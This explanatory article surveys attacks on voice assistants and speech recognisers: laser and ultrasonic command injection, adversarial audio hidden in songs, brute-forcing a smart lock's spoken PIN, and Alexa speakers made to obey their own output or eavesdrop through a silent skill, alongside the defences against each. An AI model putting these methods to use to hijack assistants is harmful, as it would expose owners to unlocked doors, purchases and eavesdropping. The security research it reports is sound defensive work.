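Light keeps its strength over distance much better than ultrasound does. With a laser power of 5 milliwatts, the legal limit for a consumer laser pointer in the United States, Sugawara and colleagues controlled a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, the full length of their corridor. They counted a test as successful only if the device recognised four different commands three times in a row. Phones and tablets needed more power, and even at 60 milliwatts the range was only 5 to 20 metres.

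In a more realistic test, they aimed the beam from a bell tower at a Google Home near a fourth-floor window in another building, 75 metres away. The command got through the closed double-glazed window, although wind made the beam wobble. Roy and colleagues' ultrasound had failed to get through closed windows from a fraction of that distance.

The attacker needs a clear view of the device and careful aim. A wider beam made aiming easier but cut the range to about 10 metres. Thick fabric over the microphone may stop the light. The owner might also notice the device's indicator lights or its reply. A visible laser leaves a bright spot, which an infrared laser avoids. The researchers tested infrared only at 30 centimetres, because invisible beams can injure eyes without warning.

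### Locks, garage doors and linked cars

The effect of a silent command depends on what the owner has connected to the assistant. At the time of a study by Sugawara and colleagues, Google Home and Alexa speakers refused purchases from unrecognized voices but let the same voices unlock doors. Phones checked for the owner's voice, but the researchers found that Google's and Apple's assistants checked only the wake word. For each of four phones and tablets, one of 18 ready-made synthetic voices was close enough to the owner's to pass.

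Some products asked for a spoken PIN before carrying out a sensitive command. The August Smart Lock Pro, used through Google Assistant, set no limit on wrong guesses and no delay between them. Each guess took about 13 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 36 hours, and all 1,000 three-digit codes about 3.6 hours. In a test, a program spoke the codes in a synthetic voice, and the door unlocked when the program reached the right one. Alexa's own PIN check allowed only three wrong guesses. Garage door openers often needed no PIN, and many garages lead into the house.

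The researchers linked a Tesla Model S to Google Assistant through the owner's account, using "EV Car", an add-on that Tesla did not make. Without a PIN, they could then use voice commands to locate the car, lock and unlock its doors and boot, and control its charging and climate. They could not start the car because its key had to be nearby.

Ford's own add-on required a PIN to unlock the doors or start the engine, but did not limit the number of guesses. With the PIN, the researchers could do both, but the engine stopped when they moved the gear selector out of Park. A thief could have reached everything inside either car but not driven it away. The key check in the Tesla and the gear check in the Ford worked regardless of how the command was sent.

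In both cases the commands went to an assistant outside the car. Sugawara and colleagues did not aim a laser at a microphone built into a vehicle.

### From one moving car to another

None of the experiments described here involved two moving cars, so they don't show whether someone in one car could silently give orders to the car in the next lane. The most similar test was on an Audi Q3, in which Zhang and colleagues controlled the navigation system by ultrasound from 10 centimetres away, after somebody had switched on the voice system by hand.

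The distance between lanes is a serious obstacle but probably not the decisive one. At 2 metres, ultrasound that spreads freely is 26 dB weaker than at 10 centimetres, so an attacker would need about 400 times the power to match the Audi test. A focused array needs much less power. Roy and colleagues covered more than 7 metres with 6 watts, though without glass in the way. Because of the square law, a car window that weakens the ultrasound by 20 dB weakens the recovered speech by 40 dB.

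An open window would let in the signal along with a lot of noise. Even with the windows shut, motorway noise is comparable to the café noise in which the Apple Watch missed one command in five. The attacker would also have to stay alongside the target, because a car travelling 5 metres per second faster than another passes it in about a second, less time than a wake word and a command usually take. The change in pitch from the movement matters little, because at a 10 metres per second difference in speed the recovered voice would be about 3% higher and faster, well within the normal variation between speakers.

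A laser would pass through the glass, but it would have to stay on a roughly pinhole-sized opening while both cars shake. Sugawara and colleagues thought even phones would be hard targets because people carry them around.

The scenario therefore requires an open window or far more power, a microphone within the beam, two cars at nearly the same speed, and an assistant that is already listening or accepts a hidden wake word. Each of these conditions is possible, but a transmitter inside the cabin, or a signal like NUIT's in the music the car is playing, would avoid most of these difficulties.

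### Looking for traces of distortion

Squaring the signal leaves traces in the recovered speech that software can search for. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ten recordings of "Hey Siri" and tested it on 14 more. It correctly classified all 14, seven genuine and seven hidden. With so few clips, a detector that caught only about two thirds of attacks would still have had a 5% chance of catching all seven hidden commands.

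Roy and colleagues developed a more thorough test called LipRead. Real speech contains many tones at once, and squaring the signal mixes every pair of them. Tones close together produce difference frequencies below 50 Hz, where human speech has almost no energy. This low rumble rises and falls with the hidden voice. Because a square is never negative, squaring also skews the waveform towards positive values. LipRead measures how strong the rumble is, how closely it follows the voice, and how lopsided the waveform is.

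An attacker can try to mask the rumble with noise, but the noise then stands out in a band that should be nearly empty. On 12 hours of recordings, LipRead caught 98% to 99% of attacks, and 97% to 99% of its alarms were correct, depending on the test. These rates hardly changed when the researchers added noise. However, they could not prove that no signal would ever get past LipRead.

The rate of false alarms is harder to judge, because attacks made up seven of the 12 hours. If the test clips had the same mix, and 98% of LipRead's alarms were correct, it would also have flagged nearly 3% of genuine speech. Someone who gives 20 commands a day would then have one wrongly blocked about every two days, even though they had almost certainly never faced an attack.

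Microphones also differ between products. Ning and colleagues played one hidden command 30 times to several devices and found that LipRead's three measurements varied by 17%, 22% and 81% across the devices. LipRead classified the attack as genuine on the iPhone 14 Pro, Xiaomi 14 and Pixel 8 Pro. Ning and colleagues were promoting a rival defence and tested only one command, but their result suggests that a manufacturer would have to adjust such a detector for every microphone it uses.

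### Comparing microphones and other sensors

A device with several microphones can compare the sound that reaches each one. Air weakens ultrasound faster than speech, so a hidden command loses more strength than a real voice, even across the about 7 centimetres between a smart speaker's microphones. Roy and colleagues found this difference a reliable sign of a hidden command until they attacked with two beams from opposite sides, which evened out the levels. They also used the direction of the sound to detect whether it came from several speakers more than 2 centimetres apart, which works against an array of speakers but not against a single transmitter.

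Comparing the signals from a device's microphones should be particularly effective against lasers, because sound from across a room reaches every microphone while a narrow beam hits only one. Every device that Sugawara and colleagues tested had more than one microphone but obeyed a command that reached only one, so none made this check. A beam wide enough to hit every microphone might defeat the check, but it would have a shorter range.

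Sensor fusion extends the comparison to other kinds of sensor. Sugawara and colleagues suggest using the many sensors in a phone to spot a command that doesn't fit its surroundings, but did not build such a system. Liu and colleagues describe MFF, a 2023 system for driver assistance that checks the sound against synchronised video. A cabin camera could in principle show that nobody's lips moved. Liu and colleagues say MFF needs high-precision sensors to be accurate.

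Outside developers can rarely add these checks. Ning and colleagues found that Amazon, Apple, Xiaomi and Huawei all block other companies' software from accessing the raw microphone signals of their smart speakers.

### Blocking or scrambling the signal

Ning and colleagues propose MetaGuardian, a small 3D-printed resin cover for the microphone that needs no access to the software. It contains three tiny cavities of different depths. The air in each resonates at certain ultrasonic frequencies and absorbs them, and because the cavities are only 0.1 millimetres apart, they influence each other and absorb a wider range. In simulations, less than 15% of the ultrasound between 16 and 40 kHz got through. If that figure refers to pressure, the hidden speech falls to about 2% of its original level, because it varies with the square of the pressure. Another channel in the cover is meant to disrupt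 adversarial audio.

Ning and colleagues tested the cover on nine phones and speakers, including the iPhone 16 Pro and the fifth-generation Echo Dot. It stopped every ultrasonic attack at the longest ranges reported in earlier studies. At half a metre, where the ultrasound is much stronger, it still stopped over 93% of attacks. The devices continued to recognise every ordinary command from 20 volunteers.

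The evidence that the cover blocks lasers is weaker. A light meter behind the cover detected nothing from a 60-milliwatt laser at five angles, but the researchers did not try sending a command by laser. They acknowledge that the cover is bulky, could interfere with functions that rely on ultrasound, such as detecting gestures, and does not stop radio interference or an attacker who keeps changing frequency.

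Liu and colleagues' SUAD defence instead adds ultrasound by making the phone play a constant masking signal at 18 kHz. When an attack arrives, the squared term in the microphone's response mixes the attack's carrier with the mask, which scrambles the hidden command. Ordinary speech has no ultrasonic carrier, so the mask stays too high in frequency to disturb it. In tests at 50 centimetres, the defence blocked more than 98% of commands from DolphinAttack, SurfingAttack and SUAD's own attack, and the phones still responded to normal speech.

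In the formula, mixing the mask and the carrier produces a component at the difference between their frequencies. For a 21 kHz carrier that difference is 3 kHz, in the middle of the speech band, but for a 40 kHz carrier it is 22 kHz, which the low-pass filter removes. The protection should therefore weaken as the carrier frequency rises, but Liu and colleagues report that it improved slightly over the frequencies they tried. Something else must contribute, perhaps the square of the mask itself. Their phone would also have to play the mask all day, in a band that some children can hear.

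### What device makers have changed

The simplest defence against ultrasonic commands is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues cited the iPhone 6 Plus, which resisted their commands in 2017, as proof that this is possible. But the newer iPhone 7 Plus accepted them from 18 centimetres, so Apple had probably either not meant to block ultrasound or dropped the feature. SUAD succeeded against the Galaxy S24 and the Huawei Mate X6, so some phones released in 2024 were still vulnerable.

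The remedies for laser attacks are an opaque coating on the microphone chip and a barrier that sound can bend around but light cannot. Sugawara and colleagues found that several microphone makers already covered their chips with opaque resin, though this was uncommon in smart speakers. The coating would not protect the membrane. The researchers told Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Tesla, Ford, August and the microphone supplier Analog Devices about the problem before publishing in November 2019. Their measurements cover products from that time, so they do not show how well the microphones in today's speakers and cars are shielded.

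## How can a command be hidden in music or noise?

A hidden command can be audible, unlike one sent by ultrasound. In what researchers call adversarial audio, a calculation alters a sound so that a speech recogniser transcribes a chosen command, such as "open the front door", while people hear music, noise or other speech. The earliest examples began with a spoken command and garbled it. Later ones begin with a song or a harmless sentence and change it as little as possible.

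### Garbled commands

In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), named after a phrase that Google's assistant often mistook for "OK Google", Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues exploited the fact that different sounds can have nearly the same features. They calculated the features of a recorded command and built a new sound from those features alone, filling the gaps with noise. The new sound kept the features the recogniser needed but lost much of the detail that makes speech intelligible to people.

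Two of the researchers listened to about 500 candidate commands each, and online listeners helped them pick the most confusing. All the chosen commands worked on a Samsung phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeakers. More than 95% of listeners understood the normal "OK Google" perfectly, but for the garbled version they wrote things like "cookie coo coo" and "I can't go back". They guessed "show facebook.com" more often than the address of a less famous site, probably because people recognise a phrase more easily when they half expect it.

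Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, repeated the attack in a conference room, with two phones about three metres from the loudspeakers and recorded background noise. They compared how often the phones and online listeners understood each command:

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, garbled | People, normal | People, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
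| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attackers had thought their garbled version of "Call 911" was unintelligible, but nearly all the listeners, who were American, understood it. The garbled commands were also loud, at about 88 dB beside the phones, so anyone in the room would have noticed the noise even without understanding it.

The same group did much better with a white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. They knew exactly what input the model required, so they could make each speech sound far shorter than a person would. Sphinx recognised one such command in 82 of 100 playbacks, and only one of listeners' 377 transcriptions had the right meaning. When the researchers put a garbled phrase between two normally spoken ones, only 24% of listeners tried to write it down.

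These results came from a nearly silent room with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, and the command took 32 hours to make. Sphinx also used an older kind of statistical model that neural networks have since replaced in most recognisers.

### Finding the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked a neural network, Mozilla's version of the DeepSpeech recogniser. They started with an existing recording and searched for a quiet sound to add to it, so that the network would transcribe the sum as a phrase of their choice. They wrote the search as an optimisation problem:

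$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta,\,t) \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

- *x* is the original recording, a list of 16,000 numbers for each second.
- *δ* is the change, a list of the same length. The first term adds up the squares of its numbers, so it grows quickly as the change gets louder.
- *t* is the target phrase, such as "open the door".
- *ℓ* is the transcription loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to *t*. If that probability is one in a million, the loss is 13.8. If it is one half, the loss is 0.69.
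- *c* sets how much extra loudness the attacker will accept for a given improvement in the transcription.
- *τ* caps the level of the change relative to the recording. After each success the researchers lowered the cap and searched again, until they found no further solution.

With full knowledge of the network, a computer can calculate whether raising or lowering each number in the recording would reduce the loss. It adjusts all the numbers slightly and repeats the process many times. A single large step in the best initial direction was not enough to produce a chosen phrase, because the effect of a change soon stops being proportional to its size.

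Carlini and Wagner altered 100 speech recordings, targeting ten wrong phrases for each. DeepSpeech transcribed the target phrase exactly every time, and the change was on average 31 dB quieter than the recording. Each extra character in the target phrase required a change about 0.1 dB louder. Changes to music had to be louder, averaging 20 dB below the original. Hiding speech was easiest, since a change more than 45 dB below the recording could make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing.

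An altered recording can also keep its speaker's voice. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, used the same method to turn recordings of 109 people into chosen phrases. They then tested whether speaker verification still matched each result to the original speaker, using a threshold that accepts one impostor in a thousand. Every recording turned into "open the door" matched, but for a 19-word sentence only 44% or 72% did, depending on the verifier. An attacker could therefore turn a harmless recording of the owner into a short command that also passes a voice check, at least as a computer file. The study did not test playback through a loudspeaker.

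### What 31 decibels means to a listener

A difference of 31 dB corresponds to a pressure ratio of

$$10^{-31/20} \approx 0.028$$

or about one thirty-fifth. If someone plays the altered speech at 60 dB, the level of conversation, the added sound reaches about 29 dB, roughly the background level of a quiet room. In music at 70 dB, a change 20 dB below the original reaches 50 dB. Most people would easily hear a 50 dB hiss on its own.

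Listeners may not notice a command hidden under music, because of auditory masking. A loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in frequency and time, so the same hiss can be obvious in a pause and inaudible under a cymbal. A single decibel figure is therefore a poor guide to what a listener will notice.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues built masking into the search in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018). They used older hearing experiments to calculate how loud a sound had to be at each moment and frequency for a person to hear it over the original. The search then confined the change to moments and frequencies where people would hear little or none of it. A ten-second example took less than two minutes to make. Like Carlini and Wagner, they fed the result directly to the recogniser as a file.

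### Why a working file fails through the air

Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working once a loudspeaker played them and a microphone recorded them. What the recogniser receives in that case is approximately

$$r = h * (x+\delta) + n$$

Here *h* describes the loudspeaker, room and microphone, the star means that they spread each moment of sound over the following ones, and *n* is background noise. A reflection that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later, by which time many recognisers have started a new frame. Carlini and colleagues had already found in 2016 that their calculated sounds contained spikes too sudden for a loudspeaker's membrane to follow.

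Ordinary speech can still be recognized after some distortion because the correct transcription is much more likely than the alternatives. A command hidden with a minimal change to the audio is more fragile, since the search for that change stops when the target phrase is only just the most likely transcription. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too weak to disturb normal speech was enough to make their altered recordings fail.

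An attacker can allow for the distortion by including it in the search. The computer then minimises the average loss over many simulated versions of the file, with different echoes and noise, instead of the loss for one clean file. The change has to be louder to survive. In Carlini and Wagner's examples, it had to be about 10 dB louder (roughly three times the sound pressure) to withstand random noise and about 15 dB louder (roughly six times) to withstand MP3 compression.

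In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), Yakura and Sakuma hid phrases in music meant to be played aloud and tested six examples on 25 listeners each. The listeners knew to listen for a hidden phrase and could choose from a list. For five of the six examples, only one or two people picked the right phrase. Some noticed poor sound quality, and one compared it to a bad Skype connection.

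### Songs that give orders

In *CommanderSong* (2018), Yuan, Chen and colleagues hid 12 commands, including "Echo, open the front door", in 26 songs to attack Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser. They altered a few seconds of each song until Kaldi's acoustic model responded to it much as it did to the spoken command. Kaldi recognised all the commands when given the songs as audio files.

To make the commands work when played through the air, the researchers added random noise during the search. They played two of the commands through three loudspeakers in a meeting room, recorded them with an iPhone 1.5 metres away and passed the recordings to Kaldi. The success rates, which measure the share of words recognised correctly rather than the share of whole commands, ranged from 60% to 96%. One command was to call a nine-digit number, and if Kaldi gets only 60% of its words right, the phone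 probably dials the wrong number or does nothing.

Making the change work over the air also made it much louder, as this comparison with Carlini and Wagner's results shows. The last column assumes the original plays at 60 dB.

| Attack | Change relative to the original | Share of its pressure | Level of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, speech file | −31 dB | 3% | 29 dB |
| The same, made to survive MP3 | about −16 dB | 16% | 44 dB |
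| Yuan and colleagues, song file | −14 to −18.6 dB | 12–20% | 41–46 dB |
| The same, made for the air | −1.3 to −1.7 dB | 82–86% | 58–59 dB |

Carlini and Wagner compared peaks, while Yuan and colleagues compared average power, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the added sound in the last row is nearly as strong as the song, so Yuan and colleagues understate it when they call it a "slightly bigger perturbation".

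Of the 204 online listeners, between 15% (soft music) and 28% (rock) heard something abnormal in the song files. For the versions made to be played aloud, the average was 65%. But most of those who commented on the noise blamed the loudspeaker or the radio, and nobody identified any word of a command in either version.

When the researchers played only the sounds they had added to a song, the attack failed, so Kaldi must have been recognizing the command from those sounds combined with ones already in the music. When they hid a command in silence instead of a song, the result sounded like the command.

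Yuan and colleagues also put an altered clip on YouTube and broadcast another by FM radio. In both cases, nearby phones running a dictation app from the Chinese company iFLYTEK displayed "open the door". No door was connected, and the app was already listening. In a real home or car, the song would also have to contain the wake word or play just after someone had used it. A car can subtract much of the music it plays from what its microphone picks up, so the attack is more plausible against a nearby device that isn't playing the music, such as a smart speaker near a television.

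### Does an attack on one recogniser work on another?

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues pointed out in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) that hidden commands often depended heavily on white-box knowledge of one model, meaning knowledge of its internals. A black-box attacker, who lacks this knowledge, has to build the sound on an open model and hope that it transfers to the commercial one, or send the service many variations and keep those that bring its answer closer to the target. The attacker can do all of this in advance, out of the victim's sight.

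CommanderSong's altered songs worked inconsistently on recognisers they weren't designed to fool. On two iFLYTEK products, "Open the door" and "good night" always worked, but "Airplane mode on" worked 66% of the time on one and never on the other. None of the songs that Yuan and colleagues tried on DeepSpeech worked, although they could make new files that fooled both DeepSpeech and the original target by optimising for each in turn.

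A survey by Abdullah's group concluded that transfer attacks on speech recognisers "almost universally fail". Chen and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *CommanderSong*, disputed this in a 2021 survey. They made examples on DeepSpeech that also worked on Microsoft's commercial service, without knowing how that service was built or trained. They argued that earlier examples failed because they contained only weak features of the target phrase, not because speech recognition is inherently resistant.

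This explanation fits the other results. A minimal change exploits quirks of one network that other networks don't share. A sound that contains more of the actual command will fool more recognisers, but people are also more likely to hear the command in it. Yuan and colleagues measured this trade-off. As they made their songs more robust, the songs resembled the spoken command more and the original music less.

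Several groups have since tried to get a better bargain:

- Guo, Wang and colleagues aimed to reduce the number of queries to the service in *PhantomSound* (2023). They asked 20 volunteers to pretend to talk to an assistant while the attack sound played. Most heard it at close range, but fewer than half found it abnormal, and at 2 metres only 10% did.
- The researchers behind *EvilHarmony* hid "what is the weather" in a recording of two people debating, and Tencent's speech service transcribed the command. Google paid them a $5,000 reward for their report and rated its impact as high. Microsoft rated it as low severity.

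### Gemini, Alexa and Doubao

The strongest results against commercial assistants come from *Hearing Without Noticing?*, which Xu, Wei and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They argue that people can hear a sound without paying attention to it, so an inconspicuous added sound need not be as quiet as possible.

One method first searches for a piece of music suited to masking the command. Even a small change is noticeable in sparse piano music, but dense electronic music can hide a fairly loud one. The method then searches for a change to the music using a loss with two parts. The first part makes the sound match the features of the command, which should help it work on recognisers that the attacker has never seen. The second part penalises sudden peaks, because listeners notice irregular noise more than smooth noise.

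The attack succeeded in 100% of tests when played through the air to three assistants, Google's Gemini, Amazon's Alexa and ByteDance's Doubao. An earlier attack, KENKU, also reached 100%, and another, Occam, reached 77.78%. Results were similar on five commercial cloud services.

The perfect score should be read with some caution because it may come from only nine tests. The 77.78% figure is seven ninths, so the number of tests was probably a multiple of nine. An attack that works 80% of the time would have about a one in seven chance of succeeding in all nine tests.

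The main improvement over KENKU was in how the audio sounded to people. Of 200 listeners, 55.6% took the new examples for harmless audio, over 20 percentage points more than for earlier methods. Only 10.4% detected any speech, compared with more than 43% for the baseline methods. Even so, over four in ten listeners noticed something was wrong. An attacker broadcasting to thousands of homes could accept that, but someone targeting one family in a quiet living room would run a real risk of being noticed.

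Later work counters the claim that transfer almost always fails, but does not show that every attack transfers. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes poor transfer to black-box recognisers as a common limitation of existing attacks, and proposes another way around it. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) notes that people can typically hear attacks designed to be played over the air, even when the attacker knows the whole model. Related research, including *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026), targets models that take in sound directly.

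### Disturbing the sound

The small, calculated changes that hide a command are fragile, so a device can disturb the incoming sound slightly and check whether the transcription changes. When Yuan and colleagues tested this defense by adding noise, it stopped nearly all their song files but few of the versions made to be played over the air, which they had already designed to withstand noise.

Lowering the sampling rate worked better. Keeping 70% of the original samples cut the attack's success rate to zero for the files and to 8% for the versions made to be played over the air. Genuine speech was still recognized 91% of the time, so the check would also wrongly reject about one real command in eleven. The test used a single command, "open the door", and did not include songs that an attacker had prepared for the lower rate.

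Attackers who prepare for a defence often defeat it. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples that survive MP3 compression, although they had to change the audio more loudly. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that input transformations may stop working once the attacker includes them in the search for an adversarial example.

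### Checking for consistency

The device can also check temporal consistency by transcribing the first part of a recording by itself and comparing the result with the same part of the full transcription. With real speech, the two should nearly agree. In adversarial audio, the hidden phrase often depends on the whole recording, so cutting the recording short changes the words. Pizarro and colleagues found that this check failed completely on utterances of one or two words, which is a serious drawback for a device whose owner often says just "stop" or "lights off".

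Their own method, PVP, varies the number format instead. A neural network can run with 32-bit numbers or with one of two 16-bit formats, and each format rounds differently. These differences seldom affect the transcription of ordinary speech, but they can disrupt a hidden command that an attacker has tuned to one format. The recogniser can pick a format at random each time, or transcribe the sound in all three and raise an alarm if the results differ too much.

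Picking one of the three formats at random helped only partly. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on English speech, recognisers still produced the exact target sentence in 34% to 72% of cases, depending on the recogniser. The defender cannot expect to get this rate much below a third, because one pick in three matches the attacker's format. Accuracy on normal speech hardly changed for most models, but one model's share of wrong words rose from 2.9% to 5.8% in one format.

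Comparing all three formats gave a better detector. Pizarro and colleagues scored it by how often it rated a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine recording, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. PVP scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on two older designs, but only 0.75 to 0.86 on two newer ones, including OpenAI's Whisper. The temporal check scored 0.81 to 0.96. DistriBlock, an earlier method that measures how uncertain the recogniser is about each piece of text, did best, at 0.94 to 0.99, but it needs access to the model's internal probabilities.

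The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. The attacker optimised the change for all three formats at once, and every attack succeeded. PVP's score fell to 0.48 or less, which is no better than guessing.

| Defence | Result against an attacker who prepares for it |
|---|---|
| Added noise | Songs made with random noise mostly got through |
| MP3 compression | The attack worked, with a change about 15 dB louder |
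| Lower sampling rate | Yuan and colleagues did not test this |
| Temporal consistency | Vulnerable, according to Pizarro and colleagues |
| PVP | Every attack succeeded |
| PVP combined with DistriBlock | Every attack succeeded, but with much louder noise |

The combination in the last row made attacks hardest. An attacker could get past PVP alone with noise 17 to 19 dB quieter than the speech, but one version of the combined defence required noise between 3.6 dB quieter and 0.5 dB louder than the speech. Pizarro and colleagues argue that people would easily hear such an attack.

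Listeners would hear noise, but they might not recognise a command. The songs that Yuan and colleagues made to be played over the air had similarly strong changes, and none of the 204 listeners made out a word. Music also hides noise better than the speech recordings in the PVP tests do. Those tests used files and changes tuned to a single recogniser. A song that already fools Gemini, Alexa and Doubao would probably still work if any one of them changed its rounding.

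## How can a smart speaker be misused inside a home?

Smart speakers also respond to ordinary speech that nobody has altered or hidden. Sometimes a speaker activates by accident because it mistakes a line from a television show for its wake word. Attackers can exploit the same weakness.

### False activations

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, measured how often smart speakers wake by mistake. They put 11 speakers in a soundproof room, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and taped a light sensor over each one's indicator light. Then they played 13 recordings of 24 hours each: five of television shows, four of American news programmes and four from speech collections for training and testing recognisers. They replayed every suspicious passage ten times and excluded cases where someone had said the wake word or a similar word, such as "Alexander"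 for "Alexa".

| Wake word | False activations, all 13 days | In the five days of TV shows | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 94 | "Montana" |
| Alexa | 100 | 31 | "a lesson" |
| Computer | 80 | 31 | "commuter" |
| Amazon | 67 | 38 | A ringing phone |
| Echo | 43 | 18 | "Eddard", a name in *Game of Thrones* |
| OK/Hey Google | 23 | 3 | "OK, cool" |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 2 | "a city" |

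That comes to about one false activation in every four hours of television shows for "Alexa" and one in every 60 hours for "Hey Siri". A household that watches each show once would probably get somewhat fewer, because the researchers played each recording twice and some passages set off the speaker only occasionally. At about the same time, Dubois's group played 134 hours of television to smart speakers, and Schönherr and colleagues say that the group's results confirm their own. Six hours of environmental sounds without speech or music did not activate any speaker.

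A second check in the cloud stops some false activations. On a first-generation Echo, the wake-word detector accepted any sound that scored above 0.57 out of 1, or above 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or in a call. Amazon's cloud then checked the sound with a larger model and, if that model rejected it, stopped the upload. By then the Echo had uploaded a second or two of sound. About half of the false activations, depending on the wake word, also passed the cloud check, and those uploads could easily last ten seconds or more. Microsoft's check was much stricter and let through only eight of Cortana's false activations.

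A speaker that wakes by mistake acts only if it also hears a command in what people say next. In 2018 this happened to a woman near Portland, Oregon, whose husband's employee phoned to say he had received recordings from inside their house. Fortune (2018) quotes Amazon's explanation that the Echo had mistaken a word in the conversation for "Alexa" and later words for a request to send a message. Amazon called the case "very, very rare".

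An attacker who doesn't want listeners to notice a wake word could also use a phrase that sounds similar. Schönherr and colleagues compared the speech sounds in ordinary phrases with those in each wake word, then had synthetic voices read out the closest matches. They found that "my cereal" could activate Siri and "all acts of" could activate Alexa. They suggest that an attacker could combine such a phrase with adversarial audio.

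### Broadcasts that give orders

In January 2017, the San Diego station CW6 covered a six-year-old in Texas who had ordered a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through her parents' Echo. The presenter Jim Patton remarked, "I love that little girl saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse.'" Fortune (2017) reported that, according to the station, some viewers' Echos processed the remark as a command and placed orders, although Patton had not phrased it as a request.

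Burger King did the same thing on purpose that April. In a 15-second television advertisement, an actor said, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?", and Google Home speakers in viewers' homes read aloud the Wikipedia article on the sandwich. Google stopped its speakers from responding to the clip within hours.

News programmes are a particular nuisance for owners who use "Amazon" as their wake word. In the four days of news that Schönherr and colleagues played, people said "Amazon" 62 times, or about once every hour and a half. They meant the company 49 times and the burning rainforest 13 times.

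Makers can block recordings they already know. To do this, Amazon uses acoustic fingerprints, which are compact descriptions that identify a particular sound. The first-generation Echo stored 50 of them, mostly for current Amazon advertisements, and the cloud held a larger set. For live television, when many Echos report the same sound at the same moment, Amazon's servers signal them all to stop. Both methods suit a broadcast to thousands of homes, but they would do little against a new recording that someone plays to a single household.

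### An Echo that obeyed itself

In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) showed that an attacker may not need a second loudspeaker. They made Echo speakers carry out commands that the speakers were playing themselves. When the models they tested detected the wake word in their own output, they lowered the volume but kept playing, and their microphones picked up the rest of the command.

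An attacker could get the commands onto the speaker in two ways. The first was a malicious skill (Amazon's name for a third-party voice app) that tuned the Echo to an internet radio station the attacker controlled. This worked from anywhere and on many Echos at once, but each victim had to open the skill. The second was a Bluetooth connection from a phone or laptop. Somebody inside the house had to pair the device with the Echo, which took about 25 seconds and required no PIN, and the device could reconnect days later. In three volunteer households, nobody noticed the pairing, and the researchers then gave commands from outside, through one or two walls.

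Short commands such as "What time is it?" worked nearly every time with the best synthetic voice. Dialling a phone number never worked at first, because the Echo had turned the sound down before the end of the command. The researchers then found a second flaw, limited to Bluetooth, that kept the volume up. With it, they tried the following on a third-generation Echo Dot, using their own accounts:

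| Action | Successes |
|---|---|
| Switching off lights | 14 of 15 |
| Calling a phone number | 11 of 15 |
| Buying something on Amazon | 5 of 5, once the wrong product |
| Changing a linked calendar | 8 of 9 |

Together that is 38 of 44, or 86%. The 99% given in the paper's summary applies to an Echo with several objects within a few centimetres, which reflect its sound back to the microphones. In a survey of 18 owners, just over half kept theirs in such a spot. Some actions required a spoken confirmation, so the researchers added a "yes" to the recording a few seconds after the command.

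The commands were in plain speech, so everyone in the same room heard them. Two thirds of people heard them through a wall and a closed door, and nobody heard them in rooms further away. The best time for an attack would therefore be when the house is empty or everyone is asleep. The researchers also tried hiding commands in songs, but at most 2% of the samples made the Echo carry out a complete command on itself.

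An attacker could keep control for much longer than one command. An Alexa skill normally closes if the user says nothing for eight seconds. Esposito and colleagues built one that stayed open by including more than an hour of silence in its reply, and the attacker could renew the silence before it ran out. Meanwhile, the skill received whatever the owner said to Alexa, fetched the real answer from Amazon and read it out. It captured all 41 of the volunteers' commands. Everyone noticed the delay of about five seconds and some wrong answers, but they blamed a bug. Only one person, worried by a blinking light, restarted the device.

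Amazon learned of the flaws in January 2021 and rated them as medium severity. The public vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), gives a score of 9.8 out of 10. Amazon's rating seems more accurate, because scores that high usually apply to remote attacks that need no help from the victim. This attack required the attacker to visit the house or the victim to open a malicious skill.

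*Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands* (Esposito, 2023) reports that Amazon deployed fixes for the radio route and the hour-long silence between December 2021 and January 2022. Amazon told Threatpost that it also monitors published skills for suspicious silences. *The VOCODES Kill Chain for Voice Controllable Devices* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2024) reports that the flaw that kept the volume up was still open. The remaining route, Bluetooth, suits a guest or a partner better than a stranger. John Bambenek, a security specialist, told Threatpost he thought people in violent relationships were most at risk.

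The obvious way to stop a speaker from obeying commands it plays itself is to run the wake-word detector on the sound it is about to play and ignore any match. Rejecting all synthetic speech would also work, but Esposito points out that some disabled people use a synthetic voice to talk to their devices. So he trained a neural network to reject only commands that come from the speaker itself.

### Skills with borrowed names

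Users can start a skill by saying its name, without installing it first, so a skill with a confusingly similar name may open instead. Kumar and colleagues called this skill squatting in 2018. According to Esposito and colleagues' summary of that work, the recognition errors behind it include confusing words that sound identical, splitting compounds ("outdoors" into "out doors"), and confusing similar speech sounds.

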